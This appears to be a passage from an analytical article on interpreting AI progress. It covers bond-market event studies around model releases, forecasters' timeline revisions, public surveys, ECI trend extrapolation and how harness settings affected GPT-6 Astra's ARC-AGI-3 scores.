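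They also tested whether the result held up. When they dropped every possible set of one, two or three releases, yields still fell around "faster" releases, though for some combinations the fall was not statistically significant. They added controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. They also drew their random dates from days with central-bank meetings, inflation reports or big technology conferences, in case AI companies were timing their launches around these. The fall remained at long maturities. It's still hard to rule out every other cause, and yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Leaks from early testers could explain this (METR had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did), but so could something else that was already pushing yields down.

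### What the fall in yields might mean

To put a size on the change in beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi use a simplified model of interest rates more than ten years ahead. Leaving out whatever has nothing to do with AI, it comes to

$$r(n) \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 n\sigma^2$$

where $r(n)$ is the annual interest rate over a stretch of $n$ years, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome that makes savings useless, $\mu$ is the growth they expect, $\sigma^2$ is their uncertainty about that growth, and $\gamma$ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. A change in $\delta$ or $\mu$ moves the rate by the same amount for every $n$. A change in uncertainty matters more for longer stretches, so it tilts the line.

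Around the releases, the line fell by 0.098 percentage points and its slope barely changed, which is evidence against uncertainty as the cause. If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, and $\gamma$ is 2, the average release reduced the annual growth that investors expected by 0.049 percentage points. If extreme outcomes explain it all, the average release reduced their yearly probability by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions total 1.47 and 2.93 points. Investors seem unlikely to have cut their growth forecasts by about 1.5 points because of chatbot releases, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

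Extinction and unlimited abundance also have the same effect in the model, because people have no use for savings after either. So even if yields fell because investors thought extreme outcomes less likely, we wouldn't know whether they had become less worried about extinction or less hopeful about abundance.

Other economists have suggested how good AI news could lower bond yields even as growth expectations rise. In a model by Caleb Maresca, the gains go to people who own shares, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer and so save more. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes the wealthy wealthier, and because they save a larger share of what they have, demand for safe assets rises.

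A third explanation is that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue responds strongly to growth and most spending doesn't. By official US budget estimates, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would do the reverse, so news of better AI could make US debt safer and lower its yield. This explanation fits the rest of the data less well. The price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. The gap between company and government yields also didn't widen around the "faster" releases, though we might expect it to if only the government had become a safer borrower.

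None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news but didn't rise after bad. Andrews and Farboodi suspect the "bad" news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around "faster" releases and still rose by 0.5 points around "slower" ones. Most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast got so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

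Earlier versions of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) had a simpler conclusion. The July 2025 version concluded that releases had led investors to expect less growth, see less existential risk, or both. The September 2025 version covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and included DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* answered the title's question with "No". MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* took the result to mean that markets weren't acting as though transformative AI were imminent. MIT Sloan incorrectly reported that bond prices had fallen, when they had risen.

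But Andrews and Farboodi had already written in September that investors seemed to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because otherwise a chatbot release shouldn't affect thirty-year government debt. The 2026 version makes that the main conclusion and leaves open which way growth expectations moved. It also reports a smaller effect. Under the extreme-outcomes reading, the average release lowers the yearly probability of such outcomes by 0.098 points, compared with 0.208 in the September version. More than half of the 30 dates are from 2025, a year the September version had avoided because of tariffs and other changes in US policy. The estimates for "faster" releases show a fall in each period, but they are imprecise because each period has so few releases.

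### Open models and the DeepSeek sell-off

The bond result depends a lot on which models are included. Björkegren (2026) repeated the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero.

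This could mean that investors expect closed models' profits to go to a few companies and open models' benefits to spread more widely, or that businesses borrow more when they can build on a free model. It could also be a coincidence. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, and he stresses how little data there is. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, for a total of 44 dates, yields still fell around "faster" releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

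Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved based on users' ratings of a model in blind comparisons or its closeness to the frontier. If bond investors were reacting to model quality, we would expect the best models to move yields most. He found no difference by the direction of the Metaculus forecast either, which conflicts with the main result of the 2026 paper. His sample has more open models and ends in August 2025, so the two results could both be right for their own data, but the "faster" and "slower" split isn't settled.

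The most famous market reaction to a model was the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion. R1's benchmark scores had been public for a week, so the scores alone can't easily explain the timing. The usual explanation is that investors came to fear that companies could build strong models with far fewer chips. That fear was about cost and demand, so it could hurt Nvidia even if investors thought AI was progressing well.

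Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, mostly moved around model releases as they did around random dates, so Nvidia's fall that day was not typical. Their long windows can also include price moves unrelated to the release being studied. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so the windows for both models include Nvidia's fall during the DeepSeek episode, though neither model caused it.

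### Forecasters

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 13 people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself have revised their dates for AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their dates later, as did Metaculus, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

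The chart shows which way forecasts moved, but it can't establish that GPT-5 caused the 2025 swing or that Anthropic's progress caused the 2026 one. It rounds every forecast to one of four dates, and some forecasters used definitions that only loosely fit the common one. FutureSearch suggests, roughly, that Anthropic's progress was responsible for the 2026 swing. Redwood Research is unusual in naming a specific release, GPT-5, as the reason for its revision.

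Metaculus is a better check because its forecast changes continuously. In Andrews and Farboodi's sample, the predicted date for general AI moved earlier around the time of only 17 of 30 releases, so a major release doesn't reliably bring the date closer. Sensible forecasters already expect models to keep improving, so they should revise their dates only when a model is better or worse than they expected.

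The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, explains its revisions in more detail than most. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The term marks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. New models' results explain only part of the shift, because METR had also released a new version of its time-horizon test and the forecasters had lowered their requirement for an automated coder in response to Claude Opus 4.6.

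Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a few days later. Yet in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had become only slightly earlier, though they had changed their method considerably. They no longer relied only on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

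The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level needed for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Mythos Preview influenced the estimate of the doubling time, which strongly affects the forecast. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of three and a half months, his other numbers would have given late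 2027.

That is a good example of taking a striking model seriously without assuming that every later one will beat the trend by as much. The August update also clarified that, from then on, the dates would be based on AI advancing as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This matters when comparing them with older dates, because removing the chance of a slowdown can make a forecast earlier without any news about AI.

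A much larger shift came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, again assuming no substantial slowdown. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human ones without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The group attributed the change to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

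This was evidence about how fast one company was working, and it did not appear in any launch table. But the update came out a day after Claude Fable 5.2 and on the same day as Gemini 4 Carbon. An event study that sorted releases by how forecasts moved around them could easily attribute the effect of METR's estimate to those two models.

Opinions differ on whether the forecasters overreacted. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were going "too far too fast". He also thought that many of them were only now catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Both complaints can be true, since someone who ignores a year of steady evidence and then reacts to one report may move too far that week and still end up closer to the truth than before.

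FutureSearch raises a related worry about long runs of forecast revisions in one direction. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next revise, because if they can, they should revise now. However, a series of real surprises would produce the same pattern. It isn't suspicious that forecasters move together, since they all read the same news.

A broader group has changed its forecasts much less. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May. Participants rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86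 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

On artificial general intelligence, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and if so, expected this in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Part of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 arises because the panel was asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts also answered six months before METR's estimate. But people who expect AI research to run without humans in 2027 would hardly expect other office work to need them for another 23 years, so a large part of the disagreement must be real.

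The same survey's panel predicted the longest task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median predictions for the three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still under way, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

### The public

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part in both, it is easier to separate real changes of mind from differences between samples.

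Opinion of AI in general hardly changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the US over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5% (95% confidence interval for the change, −7.2 to +2.4 points). The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4% to 67.9%, which could also be chance. About the same share as before said they had heard a lot or a great deal about AI.

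Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between the two surveys, so the alarm among experts doesn't seem to have made the public noticeably gloomier. It may still have had an effect. The surveys included no questions about model releases or benchmarks, and good news in those months might have offset the bad. Some people may also have been alarmed in April and forgotten about it by June. To isolate the effect of a benchmark result, a researcher would have to show randomly chosen people different accounts of it and compare their opinions afterwards.

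Public opinion can change quickly on other things. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, far more than chance would explain, and it rose by about as much among those who answered both times. A nearby data centre affects people in ways that a record score on a mathematics test doesn't. People also judge AI very differently across areas of life. In the earlier survey, 57% expected it to be good for medical research, while in the later one only 6% expected it to be good for privacy and data security.

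Measured optimism depends heavily on how the question is put. In the later Annenberg survey, 18% expected a positive impact on the US, compared with 42% of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The two organisations used different samples, and Annenberg asked about the next ten years while the Institute asked about the next twenty. Comparing one organisation's figure from before a launch with the other's from after it could therefore suggest a large swing in opinion that never happened.

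In the Annenberg survey, views of AI's impact differed much more between frequent users and non-users than they changed over four months of news. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 29% expected a positive impact and 29% a negative one. Among those who hadn't used it at all, the figures were 9% and 54%. Using AI may make people like it more, but people who dislike it may also avoid it. The share who said they hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, so the new models of that spring didn't obviously attract new users.

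## Setting an expectation before the results arrive

"New record" is a common launch headline, but it is not very informative because records are so frequent. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Someone who knew nothing about the upcoming models could have predicted a new record within two months and usually been right.

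Some records are also set by very small margins. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the ECI in June 2026 with 162.5, against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, a score well within Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable (159.3 to 165.8). Three months later GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI, but it only tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in the composite index of Artificial Analysis (2026).

Readers should change their views based on how far a result differs from what they expected, so they need to form an expectation before the scores are published. They can extend a past trend, use a panel's forecast, or write down their own guess.

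### A line through the ECI

Epoch AI fitted its latest trend to data from 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. It used least squares to fit a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had the highest ECI score on the day they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5. That line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for a separate line through ten earlier record-holders without reasoning training.

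Only differences between scores are meaningful on this scale. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

To get an expected score, start from a known model and add the yearly gain:

$$\text{expected score} = C_0 + b\,(t - t_0)$$

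where $C_0$ is the score of a model released at time $t_0$, $b$ is the gain per year and $t$ is the date of the new release. GPT-5 had 150 on 7 August 2025, and Astra came out 1.07 years later. At 14 points a year that gives 165.0, and at 15 it gives 166.1. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee put Astra at 166. By this measure the model that OpenAI's president called a generational leap was almost exactly as good as the trend said it would be.

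GPT-5 is a convenient starting point because it was almost exactly on the fitted line. OpenAI's o1 was about 1.6 points above the line when it came out, so starting from o1 would have given an expectation close to 167. It's better to read the expected value off the line itself, which was at 165.3 on 3 September. Astra was 0.7 points above that, or about two and a half weeks of progress.

A result counts as a surprise if it falls outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, the range in which Epoch AI expects the next record-holder to fall nine times out of ten. Epoch AI calculated the interval by refitting the trend line to 500 resampled versions of the data, which shows how far off the line might be, and then adding the usual scatter of models around it. For 3 September the interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8, so a model could have been nearly three months behind the trend or nearly five months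 ahead of it and still been inside. The bottom of the interval is even below the score that Claude Fable 5 already had. A single release therefore has to be very far from the trend before the ECI can show that the pace has changed.

The scale also moves a little, because Epoch AI estimates all the models' scores together and new results for one model can shift the scores of others. GPT-5.6 Sol's score went from 161.1 on 1 September to 162 on 16 September, a change about as large as Astra's lead over the trend. On 4 November, Epoch AI announced that it was replacing the statistical method behind the index with a Bayesian one. Anyone who made a forecast on the old version should check how the older models' scores changed before scoring the forecast on the new one.

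The line passes only through record-holders, so most good models land below it. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026, when the line was at 163.7. Someone who compared every release with the line would see an apparent slowdown in AI progress about every two weeks.

A trend stops holding when whatever drives it changes. Ho and colleagues extrapolated from September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, and found that the forecast would have underestimated the next year's models. They deliberately chose the worst possible date, but nobody forecasting that month could have known that it was.

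The opposite error is to see a new trend in a few good results. When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Even the one acceleration that most people accept is hard to date. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. The newer analysis separates the models by type and starts the faster trend in September. The two analyses give forecasts for September 2026 that differ by only about one point, but over five years their different rates would widen the gap to five points.

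The speed-up also doesn't appear everywhere. When Epoch AI looked at four measures of ability in April 2026, three had accelerated and one hadn't. The exception was built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on that kind of work, which may explain the difference, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A reader who expects another test to improve at the ECI's rate may therefore be wrong.

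### The same launch on ARC-AGI-3

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Six weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI's launch chart showed 99.9%, from a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The software vendor MindStudio points out that the older models in the chart had run under less favourable conditions. A person who saw 30% in July and expected perhaps 40% by September would have underestimated the Standard score by about 23 points.

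So the same model was on trend by one measure and far ahead of a reasonable guess by another. This is partly because an S-shaped curve links ability to scores, and a modest gain in ability can double a score on the steep part of the curve. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 on the ECI and 8% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, is about three points higher on the ECI, at 142.0, but its FrontierMath score is more than twice as high, at 19%.

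If scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise with ECI as steeply as those two results suggest, a model exactly on the trend line in September should have scored about 58%, given that Opus 5 scored 30.2% with an ECI of 161.6. Astra's 62.7% isn't far above that. This is a rough calculation from two models on a different test, and nobody could have known beforehand how steep the rise on ARC-AGI-3 would be. But it suggests that a score can double without a jump in general ability.

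Which measure should count most depends on the belief in question. The ECI is the better guide to the general pace of AI, because it combines many tests and one unusually good result can't move it much. ARC-AGI-3 counts for much more when the belief is that these models can't work out an unfamiliar interactive puzzle. Someone who had expected the models to stay below 40% on it for years should have changed their mind in September, regardless of the ECI. MindStudio reports that ARC Prize described a step change in interactive reasoning specifically.

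Neither number is a good measure of danger. Someone worried about hacking should set an expectation for hacking tests. Epoch AI's separate Cyber ECI uses many hacking tests that the general index leaves out.

Astra's results were uneven across the other specialised versions of the index, where Barry and Lee gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does mathematics as well as we'd expect from a model with a general score of 170. The trend line doesn't reach 170 until January 2027, but it had already passed 164 at the start of August. Astra was therefore about four months early in mathematics and about a month late in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it with 167. A company choosing a coding model had good reason to be unimpressed by Astra, even though the release delighted mathematicians.

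It's important to choose the measure before the results come out. Suppose a launch table had twenty independent tests and a reader had an accurate 90% interval for each. About two results would still fall outside by luck, and the reader could call the model a breakthrough or a flop by talking about the right one. (Real benchmarks aren't independent, so the surprises would tend to come in clusters, but the temptation is the same.)

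### How panels have done

People can consider things that a trend line doesn't capture, such as a new training method or the fact that a benchmark has only one or two results so far. They have predicted benchmark results decently, but they tend to guess too low.

The best evidence is a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The AI Digest recruited the 421 forecasters mostly through its newsletter and social media, and Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. OpenAI announced o3 around the time the survey began, so some of the starting scores changed while people were answering.

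| Benchmark | What the model does | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes real bugs in Python software | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
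| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were nearly perfect, two were clearly too low and one was too high. The worst miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was too low. Judging by the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI guesses that many considered how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the existing trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publicizing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the forecast was too high, forecasters argued that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and is slightly puzzled that they led to a wrong forecast.

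The FrontierMath forecast may have been accurate partly by luck. The 24% starting point came from OpenAI's December claim for o3, but the released model scored far lower. Forecasters who built on the 24% started too high and then expected too little growth, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. The RE-Bench result is also somewhat uncertain, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models of that winter might have done better.

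Half of the forecasters expected machines by 2030 that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet the group's forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Forecasters who expected such machines before 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

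The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel also looks too low. The median expert expected the record 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos Preview came close to that in May. The forecast assumed a doubling every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate and much slower than the rate of the previous two years. Because the record can't fall, the forecast can only turn out about right or too low.

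The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes a little more than one doubling, so the two answers imply that progress slows to about one doubling every three years from 2027. Some panelists may expect this slowdown, but others probably answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

Errors in forecasting ability, then, were mostly underestimates. Five benchmarks and a time horizon are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because a good year for AI raises all the scores together. There are also exceptions, including SWE-Bench Verified and, much more significantly, the *AI 2027* scenario, which GPT-5 fell far behind. It seems reasonable to raise a panel's median slightly when the panel has ignored a clear trend. There's no similar case for forecasting above the trend itself, which was about right for Astra.

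Panel forecasts also go out of date. The Institute's forecast was less than three weeks old when Mythos Preview's results nearly reached the predicted level.

### Writing a forecast down

Often no panel or fitted line covers the test a reader cares about, so the reader has to rely on a private guess. People revise such guesses afterwards without noticing. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in October 2025 that abilities that would have been startling a year earlier had come to seem minor, which makes it hard to keep a calibrated view of how fast AI is improving. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of that year, and a reader who has got used to the higher score may well misremember having expected it.

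Writing down a specific number prevents this. "Astra will do well on the Artificial Analysis index" is too vague to be wrong, and even "Astra will score 60" needs to include the index version, because the model has scored 61.2, 53 and 57 on successive versions. Checking the number against the test's limits also helps. Some people in the AI Digest survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

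Someone could have written the following forecast for OpenAI's next flagship in early December 2026, assuming that the three earlier ARC-AGI-3 scores are comparable.

| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | What will OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-6.2 Astra score on ARC-AGI-3? |
| Conditions | ARC Prize's own test, Standard harness, best effort level, first published result |
| Latest scores | 30.2% (24 July), 62.7% (3 September), 70.3% (17 November) |
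| Central guess | 85%, for a release in mid-February 2027 |
| 80% range | 74% to 94% |
| Belief at stake | Models are steadily getting better at unfamiliar interactive puzzles |
| If the score is higher | Progress on these puzzles is faster than expected; check whether other tests of new tasks agree |
| If the score is lower | Progress on these puzzles has slowed, at least at OpenAI |
| Cancel the forecast if | ARC Prize changes the puzzles or the harness, or there is no release by the end of June |

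The central guess of 85% is based on odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100%, to allow for the S-shaped curve. The odds rose from 1.7 to 2.4 between September and November. Three more months at that pace would give a score of 78%, while the faster average pace since July would give 90%. The guess lies between these two scores, but its range is wider than the gap between them because three results from two companies are very little evidence.

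## Finding out exactly what was run

The sample forecast for OpenAI's next flagship names the tester, the harness and the effort level, because a change in any of them could move the score while the model stayed the same. Readers should check the same things in a published score. Eight questions cover most of them:

1. Which version of the model took the test?
2. Which set of tasks did it face?
3. What harness and tools did it have?
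4. What was the reasoning effort?
5. How many attempts did it get at each task?
6. What did the run cost?
7. What rule turned the results into a score?
8. Who ran the test?

If the answers match for two scores, it's safe to compare them. If they don't, the reader has to judge how much the mismatch could affect the scores, and sometimes the effect is larger than the difference between the models.

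### The model and the tasks

One name can refer to several models. OpenAI notes under its September table that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version it offers to developers and in its work tools, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A company may also sell a different version from the one it tested, as OpenAI did with o3. Forlini (2026) recalls a worse case in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had published scores from an internal version of Llama 4 instead of the one it released, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

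Benchmarks have versions too. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic reported a score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, which tests models on desktop computer tasks. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra was on OSWorld 2.0, and only on the tasks that work without internet access, so we can't tell from these scores which model is better. Testers also sometimes leave out tasks. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score about 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

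ARC-AGI-3 has a public set of games that anyone can play and a semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for official scores. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the public score to 38.3% with a different harness, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But 30.2% was an official score from the semi-private set, so the two models were tested on different games with different harnesses.

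### What Astra could remember between moves

Each ARC-AGI-3 puzzle is a small two-dimensional game without instructions. The model receives the screen as text, chooses an action and receives the next screen. It has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays, so its score depends heavily on how much of its own history the harness lets it see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the official harness did at the time. Each move went roughly like this:

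1. The harness sent the model the current screen, a record of its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them.
2. The model reasoned privately, then returned an action and perhaps another note.
3. The harness threw the private reasoning away.
4. Once the whole record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

ARC Prize now calls its official version the Standard harness and describes it as letting the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep.

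The other harness, the Provider Adapter, runs the same game but saves the model's reasoning after each move, in a form that outsiders can't read, and returns it for the next move. When the conversation gets too long, the model continues from a summary of the earlier part, a process OpenAI calls compaction. A person playing in the Standard harness would have to work out the game again before every move from a list of past moves and a few notes, while with the adapter they could continue their earlier reasoning.

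OpenAI found that when Sol kept its reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each action and learned much better as it played. The two settings together roughly tripled its score on the public set and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses on the semi-private set. These are the scores and total costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for the four highest effort levels:

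| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Raising the reasoning effort from medium to max adds 24 points in the Standard harness but makes little difference with the adapter. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. That is higher than its score at any effort setting without the adapter's memory.

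### Why 99.9% against 7.8% is the wrong comparison

OpenAI's launch table had one row for ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ran at max effort in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness, at the same effort and on the same task set, so 62.7% is the number to compare with 7.8%. The model accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap in the table. The other 37.2 points came from giving Astra a better memory than Sol had.

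It would also be fair to compare the two models with the adapter, but this needs an official adapter score for Sol, which OpenAI's July test lets us estimate only roughly. If the two settings had raised Sol's official score by the same factor as its public score, Sol would have scored about 22%. Astra was therefore far ahead on either harness, though the launch table exaggerated its lead.

OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote, explaining that it changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and doesn't target ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI attached the footnote to Astra's score and didn't mention there that Sol had run without those changes. Many people repeated the two scores together anyway, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too.

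### A shared harness or the developer's own

The case for a shared harness is that it makes models comparable. If each company builds its own, a high score may reflect clever engineering around the model, and the company can keep adjusting the software until the score rises. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, using a harness that people had built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score evidently came from the harness, which didn't help with the unfamiliar game.

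OpenAI defends its own harness by saying that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both allow this. A test that deletes the reasoning therefore measures a setup its customers never use. Other companies' scores also depend on the setup. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer-service test, from using its own interface instead of the standard one.

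Even a shared harness may not be neutral. The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, Sol's 7.8% could still be fairly compared with Astra's 62.7%, but less fairly with a Claude model's score.

ARC Prize's Chollet took a position between the two. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any developer can switch on, and accepted that companies would then use different ones, as long as testers report the settings and costs clearly. The adapter meets that standard, but the Duke harness doesn't. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results side by side.

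This is probably the best answer, because the two scores suit different readers. Someone choosing a model for Codex should care more about the adapter score, while someone ranking models should start with the Standard score, which still separates them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest Standard scores as 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With an adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable at 97.72%, which can't be its Standard score. So the order of the top two depends on the harness, and the spread shrinks from 31 points to less than three. The Standard score also partly reflects how well a model takes notes, so it isn't a pure measure of ability.

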